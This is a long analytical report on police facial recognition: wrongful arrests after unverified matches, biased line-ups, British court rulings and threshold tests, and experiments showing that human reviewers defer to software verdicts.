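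Another rule could even make a line-up less fair. Under it, officers should avoid "fillers" (the people in the line-up known to be innocent) who look so much like the suspect that someone who knows the suspect might confuse them. This is sensible when police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance, but when the suspect came from a software search for faces like the culprit's, less similar fillers make that person easier to pick out.

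### Where other cases went wrong

Williams's case was the first to become public in Detroit, but police had made this kind of error before. In July 2019, they arrested Michael Oliver, 27, on his way to work and held him for more than two days. A detective had taken a still from a phone video of a robbery. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the still was distorted and did not clearly show the culprit's face. As in the Williams case, staff could have prevented the arrest by rejecting the picture.

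A search of Michigan arrest photographs for a carjacking suspect returned 73 candidates, including Porcha Woodruff, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), the investigating officer realized that police had the wrong person as soon as she met Woodruff in custody. Officers could have learned this by seeing her before requesting a warrant. Woodruff sued but lost in August 2025.

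Police suspected a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a facial recognition match to discredit his account, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Police should have checked the alibi first, because it could have shown whether the match was wrong. Authorities later cleared Dillon, and he sued in June 2026.

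Another Florida case involved the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jacksonville. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that the wrongful arrest of "Nick", 38, cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter for a time. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, concludes that police there treated candidates from a search as probable cause instead of investigating them.

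Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, and Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

These cases involved different mistakes in comparing faces, but in most of them police could have discovered the error through an ordinary check that required no skill at comparing faces, such as finding out where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

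The ACLU also says in its brief that the plaintiff was Black in nearly every known American lawsuit of this kind. In King's own research, software tended to give higher similarity scores to images of two different Black people than to images of two different white people, which produces more false matches at the same threshold. Arrest databases with a disproportionate number of Black people add to the risk. The known cases are too few, and come to light too haphazardly, to show how much each factor contributes.

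### How common it is to skip the investigation

The Washington Post reviewed records from 23 police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these 15 departments had policies that required such evidence. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

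The newspaper also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and found that police could probably have ruled out most of those arrested through basic work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. In one case, officers had not followed up DNA and fingerprints from the scene.

Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites the investigation as another reason to ban police use of the technology. He writes that officers "routinely ignore protocol" and immediately arrest the most likely match. The investigation shows that the problem went well beyond Detroit, but the 23 departments were those with detailed records available, not a random sample. A department also counted among the 15 whether it had made one arrest without independent evidence or many. Some of the people arrested this way were probably guilty, though the police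 may have been right only by luck.

### Why a line-up adds little

A line-up can be good evidence when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance. Suppose detectives find a man's fingerprints at a burglary. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the burglar, so a witness who picks at random from six photographs has a one in six chance of choosing him. If the witness chooses him, the fingerprints and the witness's memory support each other.

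A suspect found through facial recognition is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so even if he is innocent, he will tend to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do.

Margaret Bull Kovera, an eyewitness expert who gave evidence for Williams, said that the software had selected him from millions of photographs, while a detective had taken the fillers in his line-up from a collection of saved pictures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the result "a rigged lineup". Detroit's police chief, James White, also acknowledged after Woodruff's arrest that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the line-up.

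Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured the effect in a July 2026 experiment, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, for which they recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame to act as witnesses. King, the expert in the Williams case, is a co-author. Participants studied a police photograph of a man, the "culprit", and then sorted eight other photographs by whether they showed him. They had to get all eight right before continuing, which usually took one to five minutes.

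After a short break, participants saw a line-up of six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the culprit. Some line-ups included him, while in others the researchers replaced him with the most similar other man the software found in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five men in each culprit's line-up stayed the same. All the photographs showed Black men, so a larger database added potential lookalikes without changing the demographic mix.

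| Suspect in the line-up | Line-ups shown | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real culprit | 102 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 208 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 208 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 104 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

In line-ups where the innocent lookalike came from the largest database, participants chose him 21 times, more than twice the average of about nine for each filler. When he came from the smallest database, they chose him 17 times, compared with an average of 13 for each filler.

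These figures also give a rough estimate of how strongly a witness's choice supports guilt. Participants picked the real culprit 55% of the time and the lookalike from 500 photographs 8% of the time, so choosing the suspect multiplied the odds of guilt by nearly seven. With the lookalike from 24,000 photographs, it multiplied them by less than three. If a match has a 10% chance of being right before the line-up, the witness's choice raises that to about 43% with the smaller set of photographs and 23% with the larger, so a detective who treats the choice as confirmation would usually arrest the wrong person in either case.

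The effect may be larger in real investigations, because Michigan's database held about 49 million photographs, and witnesses often see a culprit for only seconds and view a line-up weeks later. But the experiment does not show how fast the error rate rises with database size. Increasing the database from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference, and the whole increase came with the largest database. The experiment also used only eight culprits, so a few unusually close lookalikes could have strongly affected the results. The researchers always used the software's first choice, whereas a police analyst might have rejected some lookalikes or chosen more convincing ones.

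Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger databases made participants more confident in their mistakes. Participants who chose someone rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, averaging 6.2 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and smallest could easily be due to chance. These averages also include people who chose a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalike alone.

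The participants saw the photographs one at a time, as Detroit now requires, and still chose the strongest lookalikes a fifth of the time. This supports requiring other evidence before a line-up. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 includes such a requirement.

### The "lead only" rule in court

American police departments commonly, and rightly, say that a match is only a lead. But this rule was printed on the report about Williams, and according to Osorio's lawsuit, it was also the policy of the police department in Florence, Kentucky, where the detective in his case works. The rule requires more evidence but doesn't specify what is sufficient, and officers in Detroit treated a line-up as enough.

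In a ruling on Osorio's lawsuit on 6 November 2026, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe that a court would have refused the warrant if the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The case is still at an early stage. Kilmer asked Judge Meredith to dismiss it, and a judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Meredith has therefore not decided whether Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused for now to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer may be able to raise that defence again after the evidence has been gathered. Other federal judges can follow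 the ruling but do not have to.

The ruling also does not settle what counts as corroboration. A detective with a match and a line-up could argue that the line-up corroborated the match. Woodruff's lawyers and the ACLU had challenged that combination, and she lost. Rules like Detroit's and Indiana's, which forbid basing a line-up on a match alone, may therefore prevent more mistakes than a general ban on arrests based on a match alone.

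### How many searches end in a wrongful arrest

Police also argue in their defence that mistakes are rare. CBS News counted just over a dozen known wrongful arrests by June 2026, and police have run a great many searches. New York police, for example, have recorded very few misidentifications.

The known cases are probably an undercount, because a defendant who does not know about a search cannot challenge it. In an October 2024 investigation quoted in the ACLU's brief, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used facial recognition in 15 states, and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Some innocent people may also plead guilty when they learn that a witness has picked them out. Others may have their charges dropped without learning why police suspected them.

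Wrongful arrests should also be compared with the number of arrests that follow searches, not the number of searches, because many searches produce no candidate that an analyst accepts, and many accepted candidates never lead to an arrest. In a hypothetical example, police run 10,000 searches that lead to 500 arrests, ten of which are known to be mistaken. The department could truthfully report that known mistaken arrests amount to 0.1% of searches, but they are 2% of arrests. If only one mistaken arrest in five becomes known, the real share is 10% of arrests.

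Critics have no reliable rate for how often review fails either. Wrongful arrests show that it can fail badly, but not how often, because nobody publishes a list of the innocent candidates whom analysts and detectives correctly ruled out. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, said that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. Campaigners often quote this figure, but it was his estimate for the software without any review.

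Detroit's audit could help measure wrongful arrests, since it must identify every arrest that followed a match over more than six years. But it checks only whether each arrest had independent evidence. To find out whether police had the right person, someone would also have to follow each case to its outcome and re-examine those that ended in a guilty plea.

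## Court rulings, guidance and threshold tests in Britain, 2019–2023

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought Britain's main court case about police facial recognition. He had never been on a watchlist or been arrested because of a mistaken match, but South Wales Police's cameras had probably scanned his face on a shopping street in December 2017 or outside an arms fair in March 2018. He argued, among other things, that the force had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The judges had to decide how much it mattered that an officer reviewed every alert.

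### The "human failsafe" in court

The High Court rejected Bridges's whole claim in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019). The judges called the operator's check of the two pictures "an important safeguard" (paragraph 33). South Wales Police told them that officers on the street also make their own assessment. On bias, the judges noted that "no step is taken against any member of the public unless an officer" has reviewed the match and agreed with it (paragraph 156). They called this "an important failsafe" and said the force should take it into account when deciding whether to investigate its software further.

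The judgment also gives an example of the failsafe in use. On the shopping street, the software made ten matches, two of them wrong. Police did not intervene after one of the wrong matches, which implies that they did after the other.

Even a good reviewer can leave the software's racial bias intact. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people pass a camera, and the software gives 30 false alerts for Black people and ten for white people. If the reviewer rejects 60% of the false alerts in each group, officers will wrongly stop 12 Black people and four white people, the same three-to-one ratio as before the review. To make the number of wrong stops equal, the reviewer would have to reject about 87% of the false alerts for Black people while still rejecting 60% of those for white people.

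In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on three of five grounds, including the public sector equality duty (PSED), which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. The judges wrote: "We do not consider the 'human failsafe' is sufficient to discharge the PSED" (paragraph 185). The duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so a safeguard that might improve the outcome cannot fulfil it. The judges added that "human beings can also make mistakes", especially when identifying someone they have never seen before, which is why juries in criminal trials hear a warning about identification evidence. The failsafe also did not answer Bridges's complaint that the force had not found out whether its software was biased.

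Only the remark about mistakes concerns the quality of review, and the judges did not estimate how often reviewers make them. The papers for the High Court hearing included the Cardiff evaluation, in which officers on the street found that seven of the matches accepted by operators at the Six Nations rugby were wrong. The outcome of the appeal did not depend on such evidence, because the point about process would hold even if operators never made a mistake.

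South Wales Police had offered some evidence about bias. PC Dominic Edgell reviewed 290 alerts from the year after the Champions League final and reported no bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of the 102 for women. Many of the false alerts for women came from two watchlist photographs that the software matched unusually often. About 98% of both the true and false alerts were for people he classed as "white north European".

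The Court of Appeal found Edgell's figures insufficient because he didn't know how many men, women and people of each ethnicity had passed the cameras. The 84 false alerts for women would be a higher rate if the crowd had been mostly men than if it had been mostly women. His figures also include only about three false alerts for people who were not white, far too few to compare. If he sorted true alerts from false ones by the operators' verdicts, as the Cardiff researchers did, any bias among the operators would also have affected his figures.

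The court granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not alleged that it was.

### What the guidance asks of reviewers

British police already had rules requiring human review. The government's 2013 code on surveillance cameras says facial recognition should always involve human intervention before a decision that harms someone. South Wales Police's procedures of November 2018 told officers not to intervene because of a similarity score alone and, if they did intervene, to establish the person's identity by traditional policing methods. Operators in the Welsh trial had commonly read scores aloud, so the rule addressed an existing habit. However, an operator who glances at the faces and is then swayed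 by a high score still complies with the rule.

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, national guidance that takes the Bridges ruling into account, goes further than the court did by applying the equality duty to "the role of the decision-making officer" as well as to the software. It also warns that no system is free of bias, that some bias may come from the operator, and that forces need to understand and reduce it.

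The guidance is less specific about how to do this. Under it, trained staff must review the alerts, and their training should cover how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, how it affects people, and the relevant law. The list omits practice in comparing strangers' faces and any test of how well staff can do it. Forces must also keep operators' logs and assign strategic oversight, authorisation and command on the street to three different people. This separates decisions about the deployment, but none of the three roles involves checking an operator's decision about a particular face.

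The College of Policing says that accuracy can include both the technology and the human decision, but measures it with two rates based on alerts. The true recognition rate is the share of times a person on the watchlist passes the camera and sets off a correct alert. It would stay the same even if the operator rejected all of those alerts. The false alert rate depends on the operator's decisions, but it counts a correct match that the operator wrongly rejects as the software's mistake.

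### The 2023 laboratory test

After the ruling, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory test the NEC software they both used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for 405 volunteers, who walked past the cameras in summer 2022. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets as young as 12. The laboratory later reused the method and data to test the Corsight software.

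The laboratory ran the video against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It used a far longer list than any the police had used on the street so that the software would make enough mistakes to compare the groups. The last column of the table scales the results down to a watchlist of 10,000 and a crowd of 30,000, which is typical of the London deployments.

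| Threshold | Volunteers recognised when on the watchlist | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | People falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) | False alerts expected per 30,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | about 46 | 8 / 22 / 3 | about 20 |
| 0.58 | 88% | about 19 | 4 / 11 / 0 | about 8 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 2 / 4 / 0 | about 4 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 12 | 4 / 3 / 0 | about 5 |
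| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 | about 1 or fewer |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | about 1 or fewer |

At a threshold of 0.56, Black volunteers made up two thirds of the people falsely matched, although they made only 29% of the walks. This difference was statistically significant. Mansfield found no significant difference at 0.60 or above and recommended that police use those thresholds where possible.

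The test excluded human review by design, so it could not show whether officers would reject false alerts equally often for Black and white people.

### Too few false alerts to rule out bias

Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police summary of the test, says that there are settings at which the differences between groups are not statistically significant. In 2025, Pete Fussey, who had studied the London trial, objected that seven false alerts at 0.60 were too few to show that the software was unbiased. (Strictly, seven is the number of people falsely matched with looser face detection. They set off 12 false alerts.)

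Fussey's objection is sound. Mansfield counts the software as fair if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, but the fewer the false alerts, the larger a difference has to be to reach significance. The results at the 0.60 threshold also changed with the software's settings. With the default settings, it falsely matched four Black and two Asian volunteers. When the laboratory let it analyse slightly poorer images of faces, it falsely matched three Black and four Asian volunteers.

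None of the seven was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If every walk had carried the same risk of a false alert, the chance of this would have been about 1.5% (0.55 to the power of seven). This gives reason to suspect a difference but doesn't prove one, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. Mansfield's estimates also suggest a difference. For a typical London watchlist of 10,000 at a threshold of 0.60, he expected a false alert for about one in 4,300 Black men, one in 4,700 Black women and one in 4,600 Asian men, but for fewer than one in 10,000 white men or women.

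The police have a better defence at a threshold of 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police used when the BBC's correspondent tried the system. The laboratory recorded no false alerts at that threshold for any group, and if wrong stops are very rare, a difference between groups affects few people. But Black volunteers made only about 1,160 walks, so their false alert rate could still be as high as about one in 6,900 for a watchlist of 10,000. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because the same people walked past repeatedly. Regular deployments scan far more people and can test the rate better.

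Madeleine Stone of the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could mitigate by changing the software's settings. The results support her on race at the lower thresholds, but not on sex. At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men. At 0.60, it recognised 87% of women and 90% of men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

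In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the improved accuracy and the independent testing. The centre had audited three British deployments in 2022 and concluded that none met minimum ethical and legal standards. That audit assessed how the forces governed the technology but did not measure how many errors their officers caught.

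### Leaving the decision to the threshold

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60 removed 78% of the false alerts and about 10% of the correct ones in the laboratory's test. To match that at 0.56, a reviewer would have to reject the same share of false alerts and accept about 90% of the correct ones. Officers in the London trial, who used an older version of the software, rejected at most 53% of the false alerts.

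A higher threshold also causes the software to miss more people it should flag. At 0.64, it missed volunteers on the watchlist on 21% of their walks, compared with 6% at 0.56. Officers cannot correct these errors because they receive no alert to review. The errors are also harder to detect than wrongly rejected alerts, which still appear in the log.

On the most crowded day, the software recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them, and taller volunteers on 91%. A threshold cannot take account of things an officer would notice at once, such as a man being matched with a woman.

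A higher threshold therefore removes many of the matches an officer would otherwise have to judge, but those that remain can be very hard. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other. None of the thresholds the laboratory tested would have ruled out a false match between them.

The police use no threshold in database searches, so more of the decision is left to the reviewer. Mansfield ran about 4,000 searches with photographs of the volunteers, and the right person ranked first every time. He suggests operators might need to see only about ten candidates instead of 200. But the probe images were portraits, selfies and other deliberate photographs, much better than the pictures South Wales operators usually received.

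Even with these photographs, no threshold could have separated all the correct matches from all the incorrect ones. Excluding the twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, and in 13 searches the right person scored lower than that.

The police summary says that performance in database searches did not vary between demographic groups, which is true of searches where the right person was in the database. When the laboratory compared the volunteers only with photographs of other people, 17 volunteers had a wrong match that scored 0.56 or more. Eleven were Black, four were Asian and two were white, although Black volunteers accounted for only 26% of the searches. A reviewer may therefore see a convincing lookalike more often when the person in the probe image is Black and is not in the database.

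## Experiments on deference to the software and on time pressure, from 2018

An operator who accepts a false alert may have trusted the software too much, or may have been unable to tell the two faces apart. Researchers can separate these explanations through experiments, but not from police records. They show people pairs of faces, each with a "same" or "different" verdict that supposedly comes from facial recognition software and is sometimes wrong. Other participants see the same pairs with the opposite verdict or none, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the verdict.

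### Sensitivity and criterion

Most of these experiments measure two things. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well someone tells mated pairs from non-mated ones. The criterion, written c, is how much resemblance they need before they answer "same". Edakoth and colleagues give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of mated pairs that the person accepts as the same, and F is the share of non-mated pairs that they accept as the same. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the person leans towards "different", and a negative c means they lean towards "same".

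In an invented example, a reviewer judges faces first without a verdict and then with a "same" verdict beside every pair.

| Invented reviewer | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| "Same" verdict | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |

The reviewer can still tell faces apart as well as before, but now accepts a match on less resemblance and wrongly accepts almost twice as many non-matching faces. A test that measured only face-matching skill would not reveal this problem.

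Deference can also make people more accurate. If the software is nearly always right, someone who tends to follow its answers will get more pairs right overall. An experiment's results therefore depend heavily on how often the researchers made the software give a wrong answer.

### Instructions to ignore or check the verdict

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) designed the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* with passport gates in mind, where impostors are rare. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. A label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% wrong and 20% "unresolved".

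| Instruction | Pairs | Accuracy, right label | Accuracy, unresolved | Accuracy, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Mated | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Non-mated | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully | Mated | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair carefully | Non-mated | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced the students even when they were trying to ignore them, which suggests that the Welsh trainers' advice to disregard similarity scores may not work. Italian police officers sometimes receive the same advice, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026).

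In the experiment, a non-mated pair labelled "same" corresponds to a false alert. Students who had to check each pair rejected only 48% of these pairs, compared with 69% of the non-mated pairs labelled "unresolved".

In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately built up students' trust in the labels. For the first 70 pairs, students learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs. In those last 70, students were 25 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones on mated pairs, and 39 points less accurate on non-mated pairs. This suggests that a long run of correct alerts could make an operator less careful. But each student saw just one non-mated pair with a wrong label, so the 39-point drop rests on 30 answers. Accuracy with wrong labels was not significantly lower than in the second experiment,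 which had the same instructions.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested a larger and more varied group. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pictures of celebrities. The remaining 343 judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, using a seven-point scale of certainty. The labels on the pairs were right only half the time, so they carried no information.

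| Label | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed the criterion but not sensitivity. They use this to argue against an earlier explanation, that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have reduced sensitivity. Sensitivity was lowest with "same" labels, but the difference was within the margin of error, so a small loss remains possible.

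Some volunteers believed the labels came from a computer, and others believed they came from a person. The labels swayed both groups equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications by other people (18%) than by a computer (8%). Apparent automation bias may therefore partly be a tendency to follow any earlier opinion.

Deference also explains only some of the mistakes, most of which came from the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces. Volunteers accepted 19% of pairs of different people when there was no label and 25% when the label said "same", so about three quarters of the wrong acceptances would probably have happened without the label. For the students who checked each pair, the share was about 60% (31% accepted when unresolved, 52% when labelled "same").

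### Masked faces and warnings about errors

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rely more on the software when they can see less of the face. They showed 150 people pairs of faces, with a digital mask added to one face in each pair. In a second study with 497 people, they also told some participants that the software was right 65% or 95% of the time. In both studies, the software was actually right half the time.

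| Condition | Non-mated pairs accepted, "different" verdict | Non-mated pairs accepted, "same" verdict | Gap in criterion between verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Mask | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Mask, stated accuracy 65% | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Mask, stated accuracy 95% | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

The masks more than doubled the software's influence. They also made participants less accurate but no less confident, much as tiny images did in Merino and colleagues' experiment.

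Barragan and colleagues recommend telling reviewers that the software makes errors, because the gap in criterion was smaller when participants were told its accuracy. But most of that improvement was on pairs with a "different" verdict. With a "same" verdict, participants accepted 33% of the non-mated pairs without a warning and 29% or 32% with one. A live alert is always a "same" verdict, so on these figures a warning would have prevented very few stops of innocent people. The comparison is also between two separate studies, so differences between their participants may have contributed.

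### Why people do worse than the software alone

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested whether a person and the software together make better decisions than either alone. In five experiments, British participants recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with the software's verdict. Half the pairs showed the same person. In most of the experiments, the simulated software made its mistakes on the pairs that were hardest for a real system to classify.

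| Software's accuracy alone | What participants saw or knew | People's accuracy, unaided | People's accuracy, aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Verdict, accuracy stated | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Verdict, accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Verdict, wrong only on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
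| 90.5% | Verdict, wrong only on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Verdict, accuracy stated | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Verdict, accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Accurate software always helped participants, but they never did as well as the software alone. In the first experiment, the software was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while participants who could see its verdicts got about 14 wrong. At most two of those mistakes could have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so the other 12 or so came from overriding a correct one, even though the researchers had told participants exactly how accurate the software was.

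Someone who is right three quarters of the time should nearly always defer to software that is right 97.6% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the software will be right in about 93% of their disagreements. The difficulty is knowing which of the software's verdicts to doubt, because a reviewer who always defers will catch none of its errors.

Participants were not good at catching the software's mistakes, even on easy pairs. One group in the fifth experiment saw the software make its mistakes on pairs that about 90% or more of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs still fell when the software's verdict was wrong. Neither the similarity score nor the stated accuracy made a significant difference to how well people used the software.

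More encouragingly, people using the worst software, which was right only 54.8% of the time, did about as well as they had without it and far better than the software alone, even when nobody had told them how poor it was. The software was wrong in 19 of its 42 "same" verdicts. In the London trial, an even larger share of the people officers stopped had been misidentified.

### Two, five or ten seconds

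Time pressure makes people worse at matching faces even without software. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) found this with targets of two to ten seconds per pair. In both studies, participants also became more likely to answer "same" as the session went on.

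*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 129 people in the United States judged 78 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the software's answer and could change their own, but could not look at the faces again. The software was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and participants knew its accuracy rate.

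In the table, the accuracy of the first answers is calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed between "same" and "different" | Relative fall in accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

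Seeing the verdict had a much larger effect than viewing time. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains once other factors are set aside, was 0.64 for seeing the verdict and 0.06 for viewing time. People gained more from the software when they had less time, an interaction with a partial eta squared of 0.03. The gain was 0.24 standard deviations larger after two seconds than after ten, which is a small difference. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not significant.

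The paper has only weak evidence for the suggestion in its title that hurried people give in to the software more readily. People who saw the faces for two seconds changed more answers, but they also had more wrong answers to change, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. There were 48% as many changed answers as wrong first answers at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. Participants seem to have followed the software in a similar share of disagreements regardless of the time limit.

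Hua and colleagues also predicted that time pressure would make people accept more of the software's mistakes, but they found no significant effect. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The fall in accuracy was larger at two and five seconds than at ten, as they had expected.

Participants distinguished little between right and wrong verdicts, which is more worrying for human oversight. They switched to the software's answer about half the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and between roughly 31% and 45% of the time when it was wrong and their first answer was right. They were most easily misled when unsure. When the software was wrong, they changed their answer to agree with it in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had been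 "definitely" sure.

### Hiding or delaying the software's opinion

One possible remedy is to hide the similarity score. In a second task in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 people compared a robber with three innocent candidates, who had been randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the lowest). But the scores made no difference to whom they chose, as the 110 people who picked someone split about evenly among the three candidates. Only 14% of participants passed the attention check, so many may have paid little attention to the on-screen details.

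Hiding the score could do harm if the reviewer still sees the software's verdict. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the output of real software that was right on every pair. Compared with people who saw the score, those who saw only "same" or "different" leaned more towards "same" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The two groups were equally accurate. Seeing a score just above the threshold may remind a reviewer that the match is doubtful, and the verdict alone doesn't show this.

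Stewart and Kukucka also suggest delaying the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Hua and colleagues' participants gave their first answer before seeing any result from the software, and many still changed a correct answer afterward. The delay did not prevent deference, but it left a record of it. A similar record could show a supervisor which matches a reviewer had accepted only after seeing the software's result.

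Hiding the software's assessment from operators would be easier for database searches than for live alerts. Software can return a shuffled list of candidates without scores, but an operator who receives a live alert knows that the software has found a match. To hide that, a force would have to mix in pairs that scored below the threshold, which would give operators more work when they have little time.

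Carragher and Hancock propose that the person and the software judge each pair of faces independently, with a formula then combining the two judgements. Earlier research found that such combinations can be more accurate than either the person or the software alone. The formula would also set the weight of each judgement, a task participants did badly. But the reviewer would need a way to flag an absurd match.

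Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, as in many eyewitness line-ups, so that reviewers do not simply choose the closest of several poor matches. But Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people, who searched lists of 50 faces for a face they had just studied. When the right person was absent, participants wrongly chose someone less often if they saw several faces together in a grid than if they saw them one by one or in fours. Each of the nine groups had only 20 people, but the result is a reason to test advice borrowed from line-ups before police adopt it.

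### From the laboratory to the police van

None of the experiments with "same" and "different" verdicts tested police operators, and the nearest evidence about professionals is indirect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found that misleading context reduced accuracy and confidence among a sample of forensic decision-makers, and that people with better face recognition ability were no less affected. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which facial examiners, like novices, did worse when given two seconds than when given 30. Officers' daily experience might change how much they defer to the software, but not necessarily for the better. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people trusted the software more after using it.

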